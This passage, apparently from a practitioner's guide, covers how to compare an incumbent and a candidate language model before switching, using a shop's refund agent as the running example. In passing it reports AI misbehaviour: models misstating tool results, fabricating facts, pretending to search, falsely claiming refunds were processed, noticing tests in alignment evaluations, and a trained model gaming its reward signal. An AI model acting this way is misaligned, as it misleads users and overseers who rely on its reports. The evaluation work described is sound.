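Testing several candidates requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. With an ordinary 5% threshold, a team that released any candidate passing the test would have made a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the threshold by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Alternatively, a team can try any number of candidates on development tasks, then pick one and test only that one on fresh tasks.

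Twenty versions of the prompt for one new model count as twenty candidates. The risk would grow more slowly than in the simulation, where candidates succeeded and failed independently, because prompt versions would be more alike. But a team that keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes the suite can no longer rely on the 5% figure.

Reusing tasks can also work against the candidate. Suppose the shop picked its incumbent because it scored highest of several models on these same 200 tasks. Part of that score was probably luck, and the luck remains in the stored results. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured this effect with small fine-tuned models and found that it made updates look about 1.1 to 1.8 points less beneficial than they were on new examples.

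Chen and Li prove that a team can reuse the incumbent's old results and keep the risk of a false upgrade at 5%, as long as the team planned the update without looking at those results. An engineer who has spent months tuning the agent on the same 200 tasks doesn't meet that condition.

### When the average rises and individual cases break

Even within a slice, an average can hide losses. The candidate leads by eight tasks because it solves 20 that the old model failed and fails 12 that the old model solved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) use the term "negative flip" for a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They studied five updates of small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one programming test, the older versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and each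 newer version failed 10 to 17 of those.

Commercial models show the same pattern. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite judged search results more accurately than version 3.1, but in 5.7% of cases the older model was right and the newer one wrong. The figure was 2.3% for the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. It was 28.0% for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, which was much less accurate with that prompt. (The paper describes these figures as shares of the older model's correct judgements, but they fit its accuracy scores only as shares of all cases.)

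Switching back to the older model also breaks cases. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of them, and moving back broke 21.8%. Moving back always breaks more cases when the newer model is more accurate, because the difference between the two figures is the gain in accuracy. A company that returns to its old model after a few complaints may soon get more complaints from customers the new model had been helping.

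Some flips are only random variation. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same settings, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Agents can vary much more. At the rate assumed earlier for the refund agent, comparing the incumbent with itself would produce about ten apparent losses in 200 tasks, so many of the candidate's 12 losses may be random too. To find the real losses, the engineers can run both models several more times on those 12 tasks, without changing the official score.

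How much a real loss matters depends on who bears it. If the lost and gained tasks are all ordinary refunds from occasional customers, 20 gains outweigh 12 losses. But one of the lost tasks could be the only kind of request that a large business customer makes, and the agent would then stop working for that customer. The engineers should define such requests as a separate slice before the test. They will seldom have enough examples for a formal non-inferiority test, but they can at least run each one many times.

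### Serious errors too rare to appear in the test

Some errors are too serious to trade against gains elsewhere. Suppose that neither model issued an unauthorised refund in 200 trials. If a model makes this error at a rate r, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is:

> r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

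If an agent issues no unauthorised refunds in 200 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of issuing them is about 1.5%. For a shop that handles 10,000 requests a month, that could still mean as many as 150 unauthorised refunds a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no unauthorised refunds.

The calculation should include only trials in which the error could plausibly happen. If just 50 of the 200 tasks involve someone who isn't entitled to the money, the limit for those requests is about 6%.

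The incumbent's clean test is equally weak evidence, but the shop also has months of live records for the incumbent, which provide more evidence than any test suite it could practically run. Changing the harness so that the refund tool can't issue a refund until the identity check has succeeded would be better protection. The model then can't skip the check, and the engineers can focus on trying to get around the safeguard.

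If the candidate issues one unauthorised refund in 200 trials and the incumbent issues none, the difference is far from statistically significant, but the engineers should still hold the release until they know how the refund happened.

### Whether strict rules keep old models too long

A team that demands strong evidence will sometimes keep the worse model. Chen and Li applied a strict test for "better" to 112 updates of fine-tuned models. All 112 had improved accuracy on separate test data, by about nine points on average, but the test rejected 13 and approved 99. It would reject a larger share of smaller improvements, and most differences between good frontier models are probably smaller than nine points.

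The same test did very well in another of Chen and Li's experiments, on classifying bank customers' questions. It approved 22 of 24 updates from a sound training method and none of 24 from harmful ones. Always updating would have cut average accuracy by 11.4 points, whereas updating only when the test approved raised it by 5.4. But Chen and Li had deliberately trained half of the updates in ways that tend to damage a model. A leading developer's new release is much less likely to be far worse than the model it replaces, so a company that always upgraded would do better than the 11.4-point loss suggests.

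The objection is strongest when a wrong switch costs no more than a missed improvement and the shop can easily reverse it. It is then sensible to choose the model with the better measured result after counting costs, and waiting for statistical significance favours the incumbent for no good reason. If a candidate at the same price really prevents four failures per hundred requests, a shop handling 10,000 requests a month loses $2,400 in staff time for every month it waits. Writing and running 200 more tasks would cost about $1,200.

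A strict rule is easier to defend for the few slices where a loss would do serious damage. The shop could let a failure on high-value refunds or forbidden refunds block a release, and judge everything else by the weighted total. It should also check beforehand that each slice is large enough to pass. With 40 tasks and disagreement on 10% of them, even a tie would leave a lower bound of about −8 points, so with a 2-point margin the shop would almost certainly keep the incumbent.

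The shop can instead divide the work, using the new model for ordinary refunds and the old one for high-value refunds until it has more evidence. This is simpler than predicting which individual requests the new model will get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but this clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of three examples, because the old model failed some requests that the new one would have handled correctly.

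None of this works for long if the developer is about to withdraw the incumbent. The team in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* faces such a withdrawal about once a year. It then has to choose among the available candidates, even if none has been shown to be no worse than the model it is losing. The incumbent's results are still useful as a record of acceptable quality, but the team has to make its choice by comparing the candidates with each other.

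In that position, the shop should take the candidate with the lowest expected total cost and use the slice results to decide where to add protection. If that candidate could be 13 points worse on high-value refunds, employees can handle those refunds until the engineers have improved the harness or tested more of them. Testing possible replacements before any withdrawal notice arrives also makes sense, because the shop can then still keep its current model if the results are bad.

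## What live traffic shows that a test suite cannot

Premise 6 is that the refund suite's results also hold for real customers and real records. The product around a model can change its answers. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 800 people asked ChatGPT and Gemini benchmark questions through their own chat interfaces, where the model can adapt to the user. The results differed meaningfully from those of standard tests, where the model gets every question with no earlier context.

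The shop can try the candidate on real requests in four ways.

| Method | What the shop does | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Gives the candidate recorded conversations | What the candidate would do next in a real situation | How customers would respond |
| Shadow run | Gives the candidate a copy of live requests and blocks its actions | Errors, speed and cost on today's requests and data | Whether its actions would have worked out |
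| Limited release | Lets the candidate serve about 1% of customers | Serious faults that appear only in real use | Small differences in success rate |
| Randomised experiment | Assigns customers to either model at random over the same period | The average effect of the switch on whatever the shop measures | The rate of very rare errors |

### Where replay and shadow runs break down

Replaying past conversations takes few resources, and engineers can read both models' answers to the same customer side by side. Intercom replays a few thousand past conversations through the live and proposed versions of Fin, its customer-support agent, before testing a change on customers. In 2024, Intercom tried giving Fin the whole conversation instead of a summary. An AI judge then flagged a rise in false statements, including claims to have processed refunds, which Fin could not do at the time. Intercom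 blocked the release and spent about two months fixing it.

Replaying a recorded conversation stops working when the candidate does something the incumbent didn't. Suppose the incumbent asked a customer for the order number of a kettle, and the customer replied "4471". If the candidate asks whether the kettle is faulty, that reply no longer fits. If the candidate instead looks up the customer's other orders, the recording has no result to return, because the incumbent never made that lookup.

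The engineers could keep only the conversations in which the candidate follows the incumbent's path, but these show the least about how the models differ. There may also be few of them. If the candidate departs from the path at one turn in ten, only 53% of six-turn conversations (0.9^6) replay to the end.

Another option is to give the candidate a recorded conversation up to some point and grade only its next step. But the candidate then has to continue a conversation that another model began. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe the same difficulty when Cursor's users switch models mid-conversation. Cursor tells the new model that it is taking over, partly so that it doesn't call tools that appear in the history but aren't available to it. A simulated customer can also continue the conversation, but *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated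 users become distorted and less varied when the agent under test behaves differently from the one in the logs.

A shadow run helps with some of this because it uses current requests and data. The candidate can safely look up real orders, since reading a record changes nothing, and it will encounter the duplicate entries and missing dates that the test database lacks. But the harness has to block the candidate's refund call, or the customer would receive $160, and it must return a made-up result instead. If that result is "refund issued", the candidate continues as if its refund had gone through. The customer is also replying to the incumbent, so the replies stop matching what the candidate said, just as they do in a replay.

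*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how engineers can score the blocked actions in a shadow run, using the example of software that controls a network:

> Predicted extra risk = estimated cost of the proposed action − estimated cost of the action actually taken

The score is only as accurate as the cost estimates. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit for software that recommends how much computing an agent should use. A shadow run can show what the software recommends and whether it is stable, but not how many tokens it would save, unless someone logs actual use. The Fin team uses shadow runs mainly to check errors and response times.

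### Forecasting a release from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested how well step-by-step replay forecasts live behaviour. The researchers picked user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series.

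The main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 from conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, but froze the forecasts before looking at the live results. They compared the forecasts with two baselines. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and converted the results into live rates using data from past releases. The other simply assumed that nothing would change. These are four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

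| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for 7. With smaller changes included, replay was correct for 20 of 27 rates and the difficult prompts for 16.

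Replay was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, and more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20. On the study's main measure, though, replay was no better overall than assuming no change (p ≈ 0.66). Many rates had barely changed. Replay did better on those that had, beating the no-change assumption in eight of 11, but a team doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

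The worst forecast, for the browser trick, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between their test set-up and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shop should therefore replay conversations through its live harness, with the same tools and settings.

Tools that change things still need a simulated substitute. In a separate experiment with roughly 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, a language model simulated the tool results, and another model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access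 to network services. The shop could likewise answer lookups from a snapshot of its database and simulate only the refund. A result that looks real can still be wrong, so the engineers should also check simulated amounts against the shop's records.

### Whether models recognise a test

Real conversations also contain fewer signs of being a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests, but only 5.38% of live conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. For replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates.

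Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating. It did so in 0.018% of live conversations. The researchers detected no such remarks in tests of ability, which are closer to the refund suite.

There is less evidence that recognizing a test changes what a model does. Models that read GPT-5.2's reasoning judged more often in alignment tests than in replays that awareness of a test had influenced its decisions, but the study didn't remove the clues and measure the difference. Microsoft (2026) reports that its engineers saw coding agents skip authentication and simplify error handling when the folder had a name like "test" or "demo". The agents may have treated the code as a throwaway prototype rather than as part of a test, but either reaction would distort a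 comparison if it were stronger in one model. The shop should avoid giving test customers names like "Test User 14", and could ask a model to tell its test transcripts from real ones.

### From a limited release to an experiment

A limited release is the first stage where the candidate's actions have real effects. Akinci and Chiu describe in *Experimentation in Generative AI* how Microsoft starts with as few as several thousand samples to see whether a feature works, not to decide whether to keep it. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that the financial company Nubank started each new version of a support agent at 1% of traffic.

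If a shop with 10,000 requests a month sends 1% of them to the candidate, the candidate handles 100. If its true success rate is 84% and the incumbent's is 80%, the candidate will fail about 16 of those requests and the incumbent would have failed about 20. Chance can easily hide or reverse a gap that small. But 100 requests are plenty to reveal that the live refund system rejects the candidate's date format.

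If the engineers switch everyone to the new model and compare this month with last month, they can mistake other changes over time for the effect of the model. In the OpenAI study, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's time in service than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also adjusted its instructions during those periods. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because both models serve randomly assigned customers at the same time.

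An experiment gives up the advantage of pairing, since each customer's request goes to only one model. To detect the 4-point gain with 80% power, the shop needs:

> Requests for each model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.04² ≈ 1,450

That is about 2,900 requests, or nine days of traffic split evenly. The Fin team advises running tests for whole weeks because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic, so the shop should allow two weeks. Knowing which requests succeeded is harder. The live database records that the agent paid $80 but not whether the customer was owed it, so the shop must have someone grade a sample blind or rely on indirect signs.

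### What companies found when they compared models live

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), the largest published comparison of offline scores with live experiments, gives good reason for caution about offline scores. It covers 27 randomised experiments on an assistant at Meta. The offline score came from a model trained on past conversations to predict whether a user would return within six hours. The live measure was engagement over seven days.

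In the first five experiments after the team fixed its method, the offline score ranked the two models in the wrong order in all 22 comparisons between different capability tiers. In the next eight experiments, it did so in 31 of 35 such comparisons, but in none of the 78 between versions from the same tier. A correction for tier differences, fitted to earlier experiments, removed all these errors. Many of the comparisons shared users, so the 57 across tiers provide much less evidence than 57 independent results would. Even so, developers who have checked their test suite against live results only for wording changes can't assume that it also works for model changes.

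The Meta team also let a simulated user continue the test conversations. Agreement with the live results rose from 68 with no added turns to 82 with three, then fell to 76 with eight, on a scale where 100 is perfect. In a larger set of experiments, the gain from three turns was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Nubank's offline and live results agreed better. Its engineers switched the model in their card-delivery support agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. At first, GPT-5 replied without looking anything up, but one added instruction fixed this. It then failed less often than GPT-4.1 on every offline check except conciseness, and its live results were also better. Across the agent's versions, customer satisfaction was higher when there were fewer offline failures. But most versions also gained new tools or instructions, and Nubank had used the offline scores to drop weak versions before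 release. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the scores could distinguish between two good models.

In 2024 Intercom moved Fin from OpenAI's models to Claude after comparing the share of problems each resolved over millions of live answers, according to Fortune (2024). More recently, Fin's researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a small fine-tuned model in the component that works out what a customer is asking. Offline, Fin answered 63.4% of questions with the small model and 63.3% with GPT-4.1. In a week-long live test, the answer rate fell by 0.1 percentage points, satisfaction didn't change and the cost per transaction fell by 12.5%. The researchers also say that small offline losses often don't show up in production.

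The writing-tool company HyperWrite wanted a cheaper replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Selecting a Model Based on Stripe Conversion* (2025) reports that offline benchmarks hadn't predicted which models led people to subscribe. HyperWrite therefore randomly assigned new users to models at signup and counted how many paid.

| Model | Users | Paid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (incumbent) | 4,550 | 42 | 0.92% |
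| GPT-4.1 | 4,513 | 58 | 1.29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4,557 | 45 | 0.99% |

The guide calls this a non-inferiority test, but HyperWrite used a no-harm rule, because it would have rejected GPT-4.1 mini only if the model's payments had fallen to about 33. That means HyperWrite was prepared to overlook a 30% drop in the payment rate. With that drop as the margin, both candidates would also pass the no-worse rule, though GPT-4.1 mini would only just pass. Few companies could accept losing 30% of their new paying customers to save money on a model.

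Other companies report mixed results. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that a stronger reasoning model in the company's code-review agent raised positive feedback by 6% but also increased waiting time by 16%, a trade-off GitHub considered worthwhile. Heule and Katz report that Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long sessions and dropped it because the agent hardly improved. Jain adds that Cursor's live tests catch changes that satisfy a grader but feel worse to developers. Companies choose which experiments to publish, so successes are probably overrepresented. The Experimentation Edge, a podcast, reports that the Fin team considers a win rate of 20% to 30% healthy.

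### Assigning customers or conversations

The shop should assign each customer to one model for the whole test. If it assigns each conversation separately, the candidate might wrongly refuse the $80 refund, and the incumbent might grant it when the customer opens a new chat. The incumbent would then get credit for a success that exists only because the candidate failed. Assigning by customer counts both chats towards the candidate's result and keeps one model's stored notes from reaching the other. When several employees of a business customer use the agent, the shop should assign the whole business to one model.

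Assigning models by conversation gives more independent data than assigning them by customer, and it suits unconnected requests such as questions from anonymous visitors. With assignment by customer, several chats from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, just as related tasks in a test suite provide less than unrelated ones.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests that assigned support customers in this way. The researchers checked that the groups had been similar before each test, and the same employees handled the difficult cases from both. Sharing employees keeps the service equal, but if the candidate hands over too many conversations, customers in both groups wait longer, and the delay may not show up as a difference between them.

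### Late failures and misleading measures

Some failures take days to appear. A customer who hears that $80 is on its way will probably leave satisfied, and come back a week later if it never arrives. Fin's team counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms it or if nobody needs a human afterwards, but values the confirmed cases much more. The shop should follow every conversation for the same period, perhaps 14 days, and count reopened tickets and repeat contacts. Cursor measures how much of its agent's code is still in place after fixed intervals. In the experiments that Li and colleagues studied at Meta, waiting seven days instead of three never reversed a clear result, but about 12% of comparisons changed between clear and unclear.

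Customers also adapt to the incumbent. Regulars may have learned to give it an order number first, and such habits can make the candidate look worse for a few weeks. HyperWrite avoided this by testing only new users, so its test didn't measure the effect on existing ones. The shop can report new and returning customers separately and check whether the gap between the models changes from week to week.

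Most live measures can improve while the work stays the same or gets worse.

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter conversations | Customers give up sooner | Repeat contacts |
| More cases resolved without staff | The agent makes staff harder to reach | Satisfaction and complaints |
| Higher satisfaction with the agent | The agent passes hard cases to staff | Share of cases handed over |
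| More suggestions accepted | The agent offers only short, easy ones | How much of the work users keep |

Longer conversations are just as ambiguous, since they can come from careful help or needless questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor's own model, trained on signals from live use, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

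Response time can distort the other measures. GitHub notes that slower code suggestions may have a higher acceptance rate because users see fewer of them. *The road to better completions* reports that aiming for a high acceptance rate could also favour short, simple suggestions, and that GitHub now counts the characters that users keep. When the Fin team deliberately slowed its agent, positive feedback rose. If the candidate is slower than the incumbent, the shop shouldn't take a small rise in satisfaction as proof of better answers.

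### When customers should not be the test

In a live experiment, the shop knowingly gives some customers what may be the worse service. This is easy to defend for ordinary refunds, because the shop can usually fix a mistake with $6 of staff time. It isn't acceptable if a single error could do serious harm that the shop can't undo and the harness can't prevent, or if earlier tests have shown unacceptable harm. Starting with 1% of customers puts fewer people at risk but doesn't lower the risk to each of them.

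A company can sometimes make a test acceptable by limiting what the agent may do. Gupta and colleagues warn that one mistaken action in banking can cause a large loss, and Nubank doesn't let its agents make irreversible decisions about credit or debt. If employees approve the candidate's high-value refunds, the outcomes will reflect their judgment as well as the candidate's, so the engineers should also record how often employees overrule it.

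Existing logs can sometimes replace a trial. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used records from a live health coach to compare ways of deciding when the coach should use its tools. Heavy tool use gave the best average result but harmed users with low literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The sample was small, but the same kind of harm could be hidden in the average result of a live experiment. Before exposing anyone to the candidate, the shop should decide how many serious errors in each vulnerable group will end the experiment, which might be just one for unauthorised refunds.

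## Why impressions and measurements disagree

Suppose the shop switches to the candidate, and within a week several employees say the old model was better, although the candidate scored four points higher on the suite. The employees have formed an impression, which is a judgement from use, without a fixed set of tasks, a recorded comparison or a known number of cases.

Such conflicts are common. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. It found that 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. People who answer such a survey probably test models more than most. Their answers also don't show whether the feeling or the score was wrong.

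### What five tries can reveal

The simplest cause of disagreement is that people try very few cases. Suppose an employee gives each model five refund requests to handle. The current model's true success rate is 80%, and the newer model's is 84%.

> Chance that the incumbent does better = sum over k of P(incumbent passes k) × P(candidate passes fewer than k) ≈ 27%

The candidate does better than the current model 39% of the time and ties with it 33% of the time. An employee who breaks ties with a coin toss will prefer the worse model 44% of the time.

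Testing both models on the same five refunds hardly helps. In the shop's suite, the candidate alone passes 10% of the tasks and the incumbent alone passes 6%. At those rates, the employee would still pick the worse model about 43% of the time. On all 200 tasks, the worse model would come out ahead about 7% of the time.

If 20 employees each ran their own five-refund trial, about five would see the incumbent win, eight would see the candidate win and seven would see a tie. They could keep disagreeing about which model was better even though all of them had reported their results accurately.

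People also remember some cases much better than others. *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic marketing page, describes how Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, asked two models to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon. Claude Opus ran for at least twelve hours without landing. Claude Fable 5 flew its first mission only to collect data, and landed a few attempts later, after a couple of hours. The transcript is good evidence of how Fable plans, but Schmidt ran each model only once. If each model had a 50% chance of landing in any run, Fable would land and Opus would fail in a quarter of such comparisons. Cursor also ran its own benchmark, which is better evidence of how often Fable succeeds.

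### Style, reputation and rising standards

The way a model responds can affect people's impression of it more than its results do. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers finished tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's (a difference that could be chance) and 15% of GPT-3.5's. Judging by their comments, the larger model's suggestions seemed to ignore the context, and its chat replies were slightly slower. These models are old, but people can still prefer an assistant that saves them less time.

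Fluent writing can also hide failures, such as the false claims of success that Advani found, from an employee who reads only the chat.

A preference for one style is sometimes a sound judgement about what suits the user. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding problems for several kinds of user and had AI judges compare two models' answers from each user's point of view. In one pairing judged from a beginner's point of view, one model won 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 6% after a neutral rewrite, and 77% after the rewrite for beginners. No real beginners took part, so the result shows only that the preferred model can depend heavily on who is asking and how.

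Reputation affects impressions before anyone has used the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and a page describing it. For two-thirds of them, the page actually described a stronger or weaker model. Ratings of the model's intelligence, on a seven-point scale, began at 5.46 among people who had read an inflated description and 4.79 among those who had read a modest one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the real model.

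Changes in people's ratings during the session had almost no correlation with the quality of what they produced (−0.01 and 0.11 on two scales), but had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the model had met their expectations. Noisy quality scores may explain part of this difference, since GPT-5 did the scoring and agreed only modestly with human raters. But the same scores did differ between strong and weak models. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found a similar contrast when only an "AI" label changed.

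People who had read the inflated description lowered their ratings with use, and those who had read the modest one raised theirs. A launch can therefore produce enthusiasm and then disappointment even if the model stays the same.

Users' standards also rise as AI models in general improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers. They kept only votes on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

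Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. It was almost as large after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the type and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared among votes from the same network address. They couldn't see the text of the prompts, so they can't rule out subtler changes. However, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. An employee who compares the incumbent's answers today with a memory of last year's will probably think they have got worse. This affects side-by-side comparisons of two answers much less.

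### Harder work and old habits

People give better models harder work. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) covers developers at 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026, which included two major model releases. Simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%. The move to complex work began four to six weeks after developers got the better models.

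A shift toward complex requests can hide much of an improvement. Suppose the old model handles 95% of simple requests and 50% of complex ones, and the new model handles 97% and 60%. If a fifth of requests are complex, the success rate should rise from 86% to 89.6%. But if requests then grow at the rates in Cursor's data, about 26% will be complex, and the success rate will be 87.5%. If 30% were complex, it would be about 86%, the same as before. In the shop, employees who used to handle gift card cases themselves might start passing them to the new model, then complain about how it handles them.

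Habits learned with the old model are another likely cause. An employee who always splits requests into small steps for the old model may never discover that the new one can do the whole job. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that part of the delay in the Cursor data was the time developers took to find out what the new models could do. There is less evidence that old habits make a new model's work worse. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who thought their model was weak wrote to it more collaboratively, but the results were no better or worse.

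### Developers who felt faster

A well-known case of mistaken impressions comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

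That result is now out of date. In a second study, which began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, but it calls its data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

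Both studies compare work with AI and work without it, so they can't show which of two models is better. But they show that skilled people can misjudge how long their own work takes, which is a reason to time the work when an engineer says a new model feels quicker. Impressions can also bias a measurement. In the second study, the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to take part. Similarly, if employees can choose which refunds go to the candidate, their opinion of it will affect its score.

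### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Impressions can also be right when the tests are wrong. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Change | In force | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for shorter waits |
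| After an hour's idleness, the harness deleted earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
| New instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests showed no loss |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause. They found the harm from the third change only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

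The first change differs from the other two because Anthropic's tests matched its users' impression that medium effort gave slightly worse results. Anthropic and its users disagreed about whether shorter waits were worth it, and more testing would not have settled that.

Heavy users had a good chance of encountering the second fault. Willison (2026) estimates in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spends more time in sessions left idle for an hour or more than in recent ones. A test suite that starts every task in a new session would never trigger the fault.

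But many people were wrong about the cause. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models to save computing power. According to Anthropic, the service companies use to send requests directly to its models was unaffected. If the shop's refund agent had used that service with its own harness, none of the three changes would have affected it. But the shop's engineers might have used Claude Code all day and concluded that the agent's model was getting worse.

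Users can easily miss changes like these. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can change how it delivers a model while keeping the same name, and may announce this only in documentation, if at all. Anthropic used an in-product notice to announce the change of effort, but one developer in a Hacker News discussion reported losing perhaps a day's work and learning of the change only after the quality of the output "nosedived".

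### Turning complaints into measurements

Besides complaining, one group of users analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session logs from work on a compiler. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the text from data that Ben Vanik had collected.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
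|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These figures are more useful than "it got lazy" because an engineer can look for the same pattern in other logs, or count reads per edit on a fixed set of tasks under the old and new settings.

The logs are weaker evidence about the cause. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in Anthropic's account. The user was also expanding from at most three simultaneous sessions to ten or more, on new projects, so the work was changing too. Some of the other figures are unreliable. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik had built it in response to the problem, adding each phrase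 after a specific incident. The analysis also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, but it counts only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts in February. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the February logs must be incomplete.

The analysis blamed a reduction in the model's thinking and claimed that a new setting had hidden it. Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code, replied that the setting changed only what users could see. He did confirm two other changes: the lower default effort, and a February switch to letting the model decide how long to think. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a later review by a developer of a competing set-up for Claude Code, concludes that the measurements held up but several of the proposed explanations, including some of its own, did not.

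Recorded settings helped narrow down the problem. When another user supplied five transcripts, Cherny found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The turns in which the model invented details contained no reasoning. Cherny suspected that the model was reasoning too little on some turns, though Anthropic's later account doesn't list this as one of the three causes.

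### What people notice that tests miss

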